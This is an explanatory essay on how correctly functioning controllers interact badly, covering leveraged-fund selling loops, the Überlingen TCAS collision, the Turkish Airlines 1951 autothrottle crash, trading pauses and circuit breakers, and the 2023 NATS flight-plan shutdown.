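The program kept to 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, as its designer intended. But a company hedges a portfolio to reduce its losses, and selling futures at a price that its own order has helped to push down works against that purpose. In a normal market, volume is a fair guide to how much a seller can unload without moving the price. Volume is also high when firms are reselling the same contracts and hardly anyone wants to hold them. The program could not distinguish these situations using volume alone, just as the relay on the Sammis–Star line could not distinguish an overload from a distant short circuit.

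The order also seems to have complied with the rules. CME Group accepted it as a genuine hedge, and the regulators never charged the company over it. No rule required a large seller to slow down when buyers were scarce. The high-frequency firms were within the rules too, because nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying.

The market needed the program to slow or stop its selling as offers to buy ran out, and a price limit would have made it do so. Such a limit can leave the seller holding a risk that it urgently wants to shed, and a market in which nobody can sell during a fall is not much use. However, the earlier five-hour sale suggests that the company could have accepted a delay. The program therefore passes the first two questions and fails the third, although it passes the first only if the setting counts as the intention.

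### Leveraged funds and the end of the day

Portfolio insurers sold to limit their losses, and the company in 2010 sold to hedge. Leveraged funds also sell when prices fall, but they do it because they promise investors a multiple of one day's return on an index or a share. If the index rises by 1 per cent in a day, a threefold fund should gain 3 per cent, and if it falls by 1 per cent, the fund should lose 3 per cent.

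A fund that aims to return three times an index's daily move needs $3 billion of exposure if it has $1 billion in assets. It gets this exposure by borrowing or through contracts with banks. If the index falls by 5 per cent, the exposure shrinks to $2.85 billion. The fund has lost $150 million, so it has $850 million left and needs $2.55 billion of exposure the next day. It therefore has to sell $300 million.

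In general, let A be the fund's assets, L its multiple and R the day's return on the index. The fund's exposure starts at LA and becomes LA(1 + R). Its assets become A(1 + LR), so its target exposure for the next day is LA(1 + LR). To reach that target, the fund must trade the difference, L(L − 1)AR. A negative result means a sale.

| Kind of fund | L | L(L − 1) | Trade per $1 billion after a 5% fall |
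|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index fund | 1 | 0 | none |
| Twofold | 2 | 2 | sells $100 million |
| Threefold | 3 | 6 | sells $300 million |
| Inverse (gains when the index falls) | −1 | 2 | sells $100 million |
| Threefold inverse | −3 | 12 | sells $600 million |

Funds that bet on a fall don't cancel out those that bet on a rise, because L(L − 1) is positive for both kinds. Both trade in the direction the market has already moved, usually shortly before the close. After a fall, an inverse fund has made money and must increase its bet, which means selling more.

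If the trades are large enough to move the price, they change the return that the funds are trying to match. In an invented example, threefold funds hold $10 billion and every $1 billion of selling lowers the index by 1 per cent. An initial fall of 2 per cent then grows to 5 per cent, because the funds sell $3 billion and cause the other 3 points. If the funds held about $17 billion instead, each round of selling would cause a further fall as large as the one before, and the index would keep falling. The real effect depends on how many people are willing to buy at the close.

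### 5 February 2018

The clearest example so far came from funds that tracked expected volatility rather than share prices. The VIX is an index of how much traders expect American shares to move, calculated from option prices, and traders can buy futures on it. Betting against volatility had been profitable in the calm markets of 2017, and investors had put about $1.9 billion into XIV, a Credit Suisse product that returned the inverse of the daily change in VIX futures.

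On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.1 per cent, and VIX futures rose. An inverse fund with assets A has to buy 2AR of futures when their price rises by a fraction R, so after a 20 per cent rise a fund with about $1.9 billion would have had to buy about $760 million. Funds that offered twice the daily change in VIX futures had to buy at the same time, by the same formula. These orders were large relative to the VIX futures market, and traders could predict them. Futures prices rose sharply near the end of the day.

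By the end XIV had lost about 96 per cent of its value, so the futures it tracked had risen by about 96 per cent. The formula then gives purchases of 2 × $1.9 billion × 0.96, or about $3.6 billion, nearly twice what the product had been worth that morning. XIV had delivered the exact inverse of the day's return, as designed, but the buying this required had helped to drive up the futures and destroy the product's value. Credit Suisse closed it soon afterwards.

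### Leveraged funds in 2026

Leveraged funds have since grown large enough to affect ordinary shares. JPMorgan estimated that American leveraged funds sold about $150 billion more share exposure than they bought between early June and 29 July 2026, according to 金融界's *杠杆ETF引发科技股动荡之际* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. At that time, a 1 per cent move in the market required these funds to trade about $9 billion of exposure.

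These figures measure how much the funds had to trade, not how far those trades moved prices. Because the trades are predictable, other traders can prepare for them. The same article reports a boom in strategies that follow the day's trend and profit from the funds' trades near the close. A trader who sells at midday and buys back from the funds at the close may reduce the final drop, but only by causing part of it earlier in the day. Since 2023, many investors have sold options on shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and the dealers who bought those options hedge by buying the shares when the price falls. This hedging offset much of the leveraged funds' effect on Nvidia, but Micron, another chipmaker, was more exposed.

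South Korea had a harsher experience. Its regulators had allowed twofold leveraged funds tied to a single company, either Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix, and these two firms made up more than half of the stock market's value. On 23 June 2026 both shares fell by over 10 per cent, and the market as a whole fell by nearly 10 per cent. Li, in *韩股暴跌响警钟*, reports that foreign investors' sales of chip shares set off the fall, and that the regulators admitted approving the funds in haste. Han (2026), in *한은 "레버리지 ETF 투자 급증, 주가 변동성 확대"*, reports that the Bank of Korea concluded in September that the rush into leveraged funds had made share prices swing more widely. The Bank named the funds as one factor among others, which fits a feedback loop that enlarges a fall after something else has started it.

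Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the world's financial system. At the end of August, his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) also warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. IBTimes UK's *Andrew Bailey Warns G20* (2026) highlighted the risk from small investors' purchases of leveraged funds.

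Chip shares fell sharply again in the autumn. SOXL, a threefold fund that tracks an index of chip companies, lost 32 per cent on 20 November (Phillips, 2026, *SOXL Crashes 32% in Its Third-Worst Day Ever*). The index must have fallen by nearly 11 per cent, and the fund had to sell about $640 million of exposure for every $1 billion it held that morning. JPMorgan's figure of $9 billion for each 1 per cent does not apply to that day without adjustment, because the funds had shrunk since the summer, and SOXL was 90 per cent below its June record.

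Such losses weaken the loop. A fund that has lost nine-tenths of its assets sells only a tenth as much after the next fall of the same size, unless investors replace the money. Investors who buy a leveraged fund after a crash, hoping for a rebound, also restore its capacity to sell in the next one.

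## Two controllers acting on one aircraft: Überlingen and Turkish Airlines 1951

Two controllers can act on an airliner at the same moment while working from different information. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told a crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, was instructing them to climb. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a false height reading led one automatic system to cut an aircraft's engine power while another kept raising its nose. The two accidents killed 80 people.

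### How TCAS chooses a direction

TCAS divides the range to another aircraft by the closing speed, which gives the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" when that time falls below 48 seconds. It issues a resolution advisory when the time falls below 35 seconds and TCAS also predicts too little vertical distance between the aircraft. Using time instead of distance gives pilots about the same time to react however fast the aircraft are closing.

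The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 718 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a second. When they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, they had about 50 seconds left, and at 7.11 they had about 36. TCAS issued the traffic warning and the resolution advisory at those two ranges. (The real formula subtracts a small allowance from the range, so the warnings come slightly sooner than this division suggests.)

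If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. They normally select directions that keep the flight paths from crossing, so the higher aircraft climbs.

Each crew should start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. In the remaining 30 seconds an aircraft moves about 750 feet, so two crews who both obey end up roughly 1,500 feet apart, unless TCAS eases its instructions earlier because the aircraft are already far enough apart. If both aircraft descend at the same rate, the vertical distance between them does not change.

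### A night shift in Zurich

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The airspace was German, but Swiss air traffic controllers in Zurich managed it. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation agency, BFU, describes the controllers' work that night.

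Zurich had two air traffic controllers on the night shift, but one had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The other had to move between two screens with separate radio frequencies. Technicians were reorganising the computer system, which removed the visual conflict warning from his display without his knowledge. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus. In Karlsruhe, another air traffic controller received a conflict alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich, without success.

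Because of the technical work, aircraft at the same height had to stay 7 nautical miles apart instead of the usual 5. The BFU calculates that 21:33:49 was the latest the air traffic controller could tell the Tupolev crew to descend and still comply with the rules, but he gave the instruction a minute later.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
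| 21:34:49 | 43 | The air traffic controller starts instructing the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The air traffic controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
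| 21:35:13 | 19 | The air traffic controller reports traffic on the Tupolev's right, but the Boeing is on its left |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The copilot, who had no assigned duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", according to the transcript in a BFU appendix. The pilot at the controls pulled back on the column for a few seconds, which stopped the descent from steepening. Then the air traffic controller repeated his instruction, the discussion ended, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the air traffic controller had not spoken first.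 He had started speaking only seven seconds before the TCAS command to climb.

Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision on its own. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet, enough to pass well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's descent would have put several hundred feet between them. As with the two controllers on the water tank, the harm came from making two adequate corrections at once.

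### Why the two instructions stayed in conflict

TCAS works from the replies of other aircraft's transponders and has no access to what people say over the radio. The Boeing's unit received the Tupolev's altitude and could calculate that it was descending, but it had no information about why it was descending or how long the descent would last.

The air traffic controller knew just as little about TCAS. The equipment could send its resolution advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function, so he depended on the pilots to tell him. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. The frequency was then busy with the exchange between Zurich and the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after it came, but both pilots started speaking at once, the Airbus was calling on the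 other frequency, and the air traffic controller did not hear them.

His radar did not help either, because it updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within the normal tolerance. By the next update, eight seconds before the collision, he had turned his attention to the Airbus, thinking he had solved the problem.

TCAS did have a way to deal with a crew that flew in the wrong direction. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse its instructions, so that the Boeing would climb and the Tupolev would continue down. According to the BFU, it could do so only if:

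- at least nine seconds had passed since the first resolution advisory
- at least four seconds remained before the predicted collision
- the new directions would give more vertical distance than the old ones, and over 100 feet
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new order, which here meant the Tupolev below the Boeing.

The Tupolev's TCAS memory survived the crash, and it contained altitudes and descent rates for both aircraft.

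| Time (UTC) | Tupolev altitude (feet) | Tupolev descent (feet/min) | Boeing altitude (feet) | Boeing descent (feet/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:35:10 | 35,712 | 1,871 | 35,840 | 1,462 |
| 21:35:18 | 35,456 | 2,347 | 35,456 | 2,640 |
| 21:35:25 | 35,200 | 1,920 | 35,200 | 2,370 |
| 21:35:31 | 34,944 | 1,841 | 34,944 | 2,392 |

The unit stored altitudes in steps of 128 feet, so the first row does not prove that the gap exceeded 100 feet, and the BFU concluded that the conditions for a reversal were not met. The Tupolev was at first descending faster and getting below the Boeing. Then the Boeing's crew obeyed the TCAS instruction to descend faster, which closed the gap and helped to prevent the reversal that might have saved them.

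The 100-foot condition was meant to prevent two aircraft at nearly the same height from receiving one reversal after another, which could have happened without it and would have made pilots stop trusting the system. But engineers had developed a modification to the reversal logic before the accident. When EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter with the modified logic, TCAS issued a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

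### What the manuals said about priority

The designers of TCAS assumed that a crew would follow a resolution advisory whatever an air traffic controller had said. The documents that pilots and airlines relied on were much less consistent. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, left pilots free to use their "best judgement" to resolve a conflict. It also warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but the warning was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide required crews to follow an advisory that conflicted with an air traffic controller's instructions, but it also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that those instructions came first.

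The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. It described correctly following air traffic control instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the investigators believed that both crews followed the procedures in their training. That is too generous to the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition, but it would be unfair to blame them as though the rule had been clear. They also hadn't practised with TCAS in a simulator, since their airline had none that was suitably equipped, and Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. The Boeing's pilots had trained in a simulator and had clearer guidance.

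### Who acted correctly at Überlingen

With people, the first of the three questions asks whether they did what those who designed their role intended.

| Controller | Did what its designer intended? | Complied with its rules? | Did what the whole system needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two TCAS units | Yes | Yes | No, once the Tupolev's crew had disobeyed |
| The Boeing's crew | Yes | Yes | No, but they could not have known |
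| The Tupolev's crew | No, by the intentions of TCAS's designers | Not fully, and their rules conflicted | No |
| The air traffic controller | No | No | No |

Überlingen was an interaction failure, but not everything worked. The TCAS units and the Boeing's crew each acted correctly. The crew obeyed its TCAS promptly but still collided with the Tupolev, because the safety of the manoeuvre depended on what the other crew did. The air traffic controller, however, noticed the conflict too late and gave the Tupolev a wrong position for the Boeing.

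His employer, Skyguide, had made such mistakes more likely. It had left him alone with three aircraft, two desks and equipment whose limitations nobody had explained. However, he and his colleague had not read the written instructions for the technical work. The BFU considers the traffic itself manageable for one person. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for EUROCONTROL, argues that the investigators said too little about how Skyguide should have assessed the risks of the technical work beforehand. Johnson also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

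Johnson's point matters because the maintenance weakened several defences together. The conflict display, the telephones and the second air traffic controller could each have compensated for the loss of another, but all three were unavailable at 21:34. Someone who checked each absence separately might have found it tolerable.

### The earlier warning from Japan

A very similar encounter had taken place 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, near Yaizu in Japan. An air traffic controller in Tokyo received a conflict alert for two Japan Airlines aircraft, a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in level flight. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but confused the flight numbers and told the 747 instead. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew followed the air traffic controller, the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended.

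This happened in daylight, and the crews could see each other. The 747's captain dived beneath the DC-10 at the last moment, which seriously injured nine people on board but avoided a collision. At Überlingen it was dark, and the pilots could not judge the other aircraft's height or path from its lights until it was too late.

Japanese investigators had worked for months on recommendations to ICAO that crews should always comply with a resolution advisory, and issued them a few weeks after the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), a study of late and missing reversals, also lists events in Belgium, France and Germany between July 2001 and February 2002. By mid-2002, EUROCONTROL's researchers had estimated the chance of a late reversal while the other aircraft was flying against its advisory at 4.7 in a million per flight hour in Europe, or about once in 210,000 hours.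 Although any one pilot would rarely encounter this, it would not be rare across Europe's air traffic.

### A priority rule and new logic

The BFU asked ICAO on 1 October 2002 to require pilots to follow resolution advisories even against an air traffic controller's instructions. ICAO's council adopted stronger procedures on 13 March 2003, which took effect on 27 November. Pilots must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. The rule deals with the conflict by giving TCAS sole authority over the aircraft's vertical movement for roughly the last half-minute.

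ICAO's procedures already barred air traffic controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a resolution advisory. At Überlingen that rule had no effect because the report came late and the air traffic controller did not hear it. The 2003 rule works better in such a case because the crew must act on an instruction they can hear in the cockpit, whether or not the air traffic controller knows about it. But a crew may still hear two opposite instructions and choose the wrong one.

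In June 2011, an air traffic control error put a Germanwings Airbus A319 and a small Hahn Air business jet in conflict near Bern, Switzerland. TCAS directed the Airbus crew to descend and the business jet's crew to climb, but the business jet's crew then accepted a controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed less than a nautical mile apart at almost the same height. The rule that TCAS instructions take priority over a controller's had been in force for more than seven years, and both of the business jet's pilots were experienced.

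Engineers therefore also changed TCAS to better handle pilots who do not follow its instructions. Version 7.1, whose technical standard dates from June 2008, can reverse its instructions when two aircraft are climbing or descending together, as they were at Überlingen. It checks whether an aircraft is moving in the direction of its advisory instead of waiting for a 100-foot gap that may never appear.

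Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old instruction meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists these unintentional responses among the safety problems of the older version. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested version 7.1 in more than eight million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft.

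Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on older ones by 1 December 2015, according to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012) by IFALPA, the pilots' federation. The deadline for older aircraft came more than 13 years after the collision, while changing the rule for pilots took less than 17 months. Engineers already had an early form of the better reversal logic before the collision.

Even with better logic, a reversal helps only if the crew that obeyed the first instruction also obeys the opposite one a few seconds later, and the crew that disobeyed keeps going the same way. If the second crew starts following its original advisory just as the other aircraft reverses, both aircraft will again climb or descend together.

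### Turkish Airlines 1951: a false height near Amsterdam

The two controllers that conflicted at Überlingen were a person and a machine, but on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 the autothrottle and the autopilot were both automatic. An autothrottle adjusts engine power, normally to hold the speed the pilots have selected, and an autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the flight path. During an approach, the autopilot follows the glide path, a radio beam that slopes down to the runway, and relies on the autothrottle to supply enough power.

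The Boeing 737-800 was approaching Schiphol airport from Istanbul on 25 February 2009 with 135 people on board. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The Dutch Safety Board announced a week after the crash that the left altimeter's reading had suddenly changed to −8 feet when the aircraft was at 1,950 feet. The right altimeter still gave the correct height.

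The autothrottle used the left altimeter, while the active right-hand autopilot used the right one. The autothrottle could have switched to the right altimeter if the left had signalled a fault, but the left system classed its false reading as valid, according to the Dutch findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The autothrottle then entered "retard flare", a mode that cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown and normally engages below 27 feet. The autopilot correctly treated the aircraft as still well above the ground and kept following the glide path.

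Dekker (2023), who studied the human factors of the accident for the Dutch Safety Board, points out that the autothrottle had stopped holding the selected speed and no longer protected the aircraft from flying too slowly. The crew had noticed trouble with the left altimeter earlier in the descent, but they had no warning that it could affect the engines. The cockpit displayed the word "RETARD", but Dekker notes that this word was not unique to the landing mode.

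### A hundred seconds at idle

The approach hid the fault from the crew. In the published procedure, an aircraft at 2,000 feet meets the glide path 6.2 nautical miles from the runway. Air traffic control had brought flight 1951 in closer, and it lined up with the runway only 5.5 nautical miles out. A glide path slopes at about three degrees, or 318 feet per nautical mile, so the aircraft was roughly 200 feet too high. The crew had to descend steeply while slowing down, and pilots expect the engines to be near idle during such a descent.

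AeroSafety World (2010) reproduces the Dutch investigators' diagram of the approach, which shows the mode changing between 10:24:09 and 10:24:23 local time, as the aircraft left 2,000 feet at 175 knots. The engines then stayed at idle for about 100 seconds. For the first 70 seconds this did no harm, because the aircraft was slowing towards the 144 knots the crew had selected. The aircraft should then have held that speed, but the autothrottle did not add power.

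An airliner descending on a three-degree slope with its wheels and flaps down and no useful thrust from its engines can lose roughly 42 knots in 30 seconds. This estimate assumes that drag equals 12.5 per cent of the aircraft's weight. Gravity pulls the aircraft forward with about 5.2 per cent of its weight, and the remaining drag of 7.3 per cent slows it by about 0.7 metres per second, or 1.4 knots, every second.

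Flight 1951 lost a similar amount and slowed to about 107 knots. At the same angle to the airflow, a wing's lift is proportional to the square of the airspeed, so at 107 knots it produces only 55 per cent of its lift at 144. The autopilot had to raise the nose to make up the difference and stay on the glide path. That increased the drag, which slowed the aircraft further, so the autopilot had to raise the nose even more. This reinforcing feedback could continue only until the wing reached the angle at which it stalls and loses much of its lift.

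Just below 500 feet, the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, which apparently interrupted the first officer's movement. The autothrottle, still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, the crew applied full power, but by then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover. It hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at 10:26. Nine people died and 120 were injured, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

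### Were both automatic systems correct?

The autopilot worked as designed, holding the glide path for as long as the wing could supply the lift. The autothrottle also responded correctly to the height it received. The failure was in the altimeter, which indicated that the aircraft was just above the runway, where the autothrottle is meant to reduce power.

The aircraft's design was at fault as well as the altimeter. A second altimeter had the correct reading, which differed from the false one by nearly 2,000 feet, but no comparison of the two stopped the autothrottle from acting on the false value. The pilot and writer Albright (2016) says that Boeing knew a faulty radio altimeter could trigger the landing mode in flight, but reasoned that the other cockpit warnings would be enough. Radio altimeters were also the most frequent maintenance complaint on Turkish Airlines' 737-800s.

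Boeing's reasoning had some basis, because the crew had several chances to notice the problem. The speed display showed how slow the aircraft was, and the nose was unusually high. The airline's procedures also required the crew to abandon any approach that was not stable at 1,000 feet, and FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* reports that this one was unstable. The crew were still completing their checks, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit acted on the falling speed in time.

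The autothrottle and autopilot therefore pass the first of the three questions, and investigators found no operating rule that either had broken. The crew fail the second, because they continued an unstable approach. On the third, the aircraft needed power from the autothrottle, and without that power it needed the autopilot to lower the nose, even if that meant leaving the glide path. A pilot who sees the speed falling can leave the path to save the aircraft, but this autopilot kept to it. The autothrottle was no longer controlling speed, and the pilots had not noticed that this task was now theirs.

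## Automatic stops that spread the disruption: air traffic, shares and trains

The autothrottle on flight 1951 kept acting on a height reading that was wrong by nearly 2,000 feet. Engineers often guard against such errors by making a controller stop when its input passes a set limit or makes no sense. But stopping is safe for the rest of the system only if nothing else depends on the part that stops, its backup does not stop for the same reason, and it can restart quickly. At least one of these conditions was not met in the American stock market in August 2015, in British air traffic control in August 2023 and on some London commuter trains in August 2019.

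### Shares without prices, 24 August 2015

After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain the rules in force that day. Each share had a price band around a reference price, usually its average over the last five minutes. For large companies and heavily traded funds, the band was 5 per cent either way, or 10 per cent in the first 15 minutes of the day. If offers stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share paused everywhere for at least five minutes.

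An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and investors trade units of the fund on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep a unit's price close to the value of its basket, which requires knowing what the basket is worth. Suppose half of a $100 basket has fallen by 8 per cent and the other half is not trading. The unit is worth $92 if the other half has also fallen by 8 per cent, but only $86 if it has fallen by 20 per cent, so a cautious trader will offer no more than $86.

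On Monday 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in markets abroad, investors sold heavily when the American market opened at 9:30. There were 1,278 trading pauses that day, against 39 on a typical day, according to the New York Stock Exchange's review by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. The SEC's staff found that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports. Four-fifths of all exchange-traded products had no pause.

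The staff's research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, compares several measures of the same 500 companies. The table adds a figure from the investment site InvestSMART for IVV, a large fund tracking the same index.

| Measure of the S&P 500 | Largest fall from Friday's close |
|---|---|
| Published index | 5.2% |
| E-mini futures | 7% |
| SPY, the most heavily traded fund | 7.8% |
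| SPY's basket, at the latest trade prices | 8% |
| IVV | 26% |

At its lowest, IVV traded about 20 percentage points below the value of the shares it held. SPY held shares in the same companies but stayed close to the value of its holdings, so missing share prices cannot fully explain IVV's gap.

Most of the missing prices came from late openings rather than pauses. Only about 220 pauses were in ordinary shares, but on volatile days the New York Stock Exchange could delay a share's opening while staff looked for a fair price. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. Wilson and colleagues call the late openings a secondary factor at most. The exchange had an interest in that conclusion, but good evidence supports it. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that QQQ, a fund holding only shares listed on the rival Nasdaq exchange, also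 traded far below the value of its basket, even though all the shares in the basket had opened on time.

Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most offers from other traders were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the fewest. Missing prices probably made that shortage worse, since traders could not value the baskets or hedge by selling paused shares. Some trading programs also appear to have shut down because they treated the strange prices as data errors.

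The pauses then slowed the recovery. About 60 per cent of them came while prices were rising, and most of those came after 9:45, when the bands had narrowed. One market maker told the exchange that the bands meant "elevator down" and "stairs up". Suppose a fund drops from $100 to $75 in the first 15 minutes. With a 10 per cent band, it pauses twice on the way down, at $90 and $81. With a 5 per cent band, it pauses five times on the way back up if it reopens each time at the price where it stopped, so the recovery takes at least 25 minutes.

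The pauses followed the exchanges' rules and worked as intended for a single share, but it is less clear whether they helped the market as a whole. They prevented some trades at absurd prices. They also left other traders without information they needed and held prices down after buyers had returned. The designers had mainly expected trouble in one share at a time, such as a mistyped order, and had not tested the scheme in a market-wide fall.

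Exchanges have since changed several of the rules. From July 2016, a share with no opening trade took its first reference price from the previous day's close, which Wilson and colleagues expected to remove 80 to 90 per cent of spurious pauses. Another amendment set common rules for reopening after a pause, according to Markets Media. In February 2020, the exchanges dropped the wider opening bands for some securities. In its *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the committee of exchanges that runs the LULD Plan found no need to adjust the bands further.

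### Stopping the whole market at once

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares at once, so a fund cannot keep trading while the shares it holds are halted. American exchanges adopted the first version in 1988, after the 1987 crash, and have revised it several times.

| In force from | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow Jones average | 1 hour |
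| | 400 points | 2 hours |
| 1997 | 350 points | 30 minutes |
| | 550 points | 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10% of the Dow | up to 1 hour |
| | 20% | up to 2 hours |
| | 30% | rest of the day |
| 2013 | 7% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes |
| | 13% | 15 minutes |
| | 20% | rest of the day |

The early thresholds were set in points, so they became more sensitive as share prices rose. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was nearly 12 per cent of the Dow, but by October 1997 a fall of 350 points was only about 4.5 per cent. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell far enough to trigger both halts, and the market closed early after a loss of about 7 per cent. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. The relays at the Beck plant had become too sensitive in a similar way, because their setting stayed the same while the load grew.

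The 10 per cent threshold was too high to halt trading during the flash crash, so the exchanges lowered the first trigger to 7 per cent and shortened the halt. They ran these rules as a pilot until July 2021, when the New York Stock Exchange applied to make them permanent in a filing that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). The SEC approved the change in 2022.

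The 7 per cent halt did not trigger on 24 August 2015, although SPY's basket had fallen by 8 per cent. The circuit breaker used the published index, which still counted unopened shares at Friday's prices. If half the market by value has fallen by 8 per cent and the other half has not opened, an index calculated this way shows a fall of only 4 per cent. The breaker applied its rule correctly, but the delayed openings had made the index too high.

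A known threshold can also change how people trade before the market reaches it. An investor who fears being unable to sell during a halt may sell early, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In October 1997, trading resumed at 15:06 after the first halt, and the Dow fell another 200 points to the second threshold in 24 minutes.

China had a worse experience in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 4 and 7 January, prices hit the second threshold within minutes of the pause ending. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme the next day. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to do so quickly, before the market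 closed for the day.

These episodes do not show how strong the effect is, because traders also sell heavily in a severe fall when no halt is near. Some more direct evidence comes from 2015. Market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell, told the New York Stock Exchange that they had held back partly because a market-wide halt seemed close and could leave them holding shares for an unexpectedly long time. A withdrawal of buyers pushes prices towards the threshold, as a rush to sell does. However, the firms were explaining their own conduct, and they named several other causes.

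The American circuit breaker halted share trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices never fell as far as the 13 per cent threshold, and a study by exchanges and traders concluded that the halts had calmed the market. On those days the breaker did well on the first two questions, and probably on the third.

### Two copies of the same program, 28 August 2023

NATS, which manages most air traffic over Britain, had a main computer for processing flight plans and a backup in a separate room with its own power supply. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, commissioned, describes how one flight plan stopped both computers.

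The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It complied fully with international rules and listed waypoints, the named positions along a route. EUROCONTROL added more waypoints, as it normally does, and sent the plan to NATS. The software then had to find the part of the route inside British airspace:

1. It identified the entry point, APSOV.
2. It looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected SITET and then ETRAT, because EUROCONTROL had added both.
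3. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and found DVL in the original plan.
4. That DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. According to the software, the flight now left British airspace long before entering it.
5. The software treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself, so that no false data would reach air traffic controllers.

The second computer took over, received the same plan and ran the same program, so it stopped too. Both had shut down within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

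Having two computers protects well against hardware faults. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking on a given day, both will break on the same day about once in a million days. But both run the same software, so a flight plan that stops the first computer will also stop the second.

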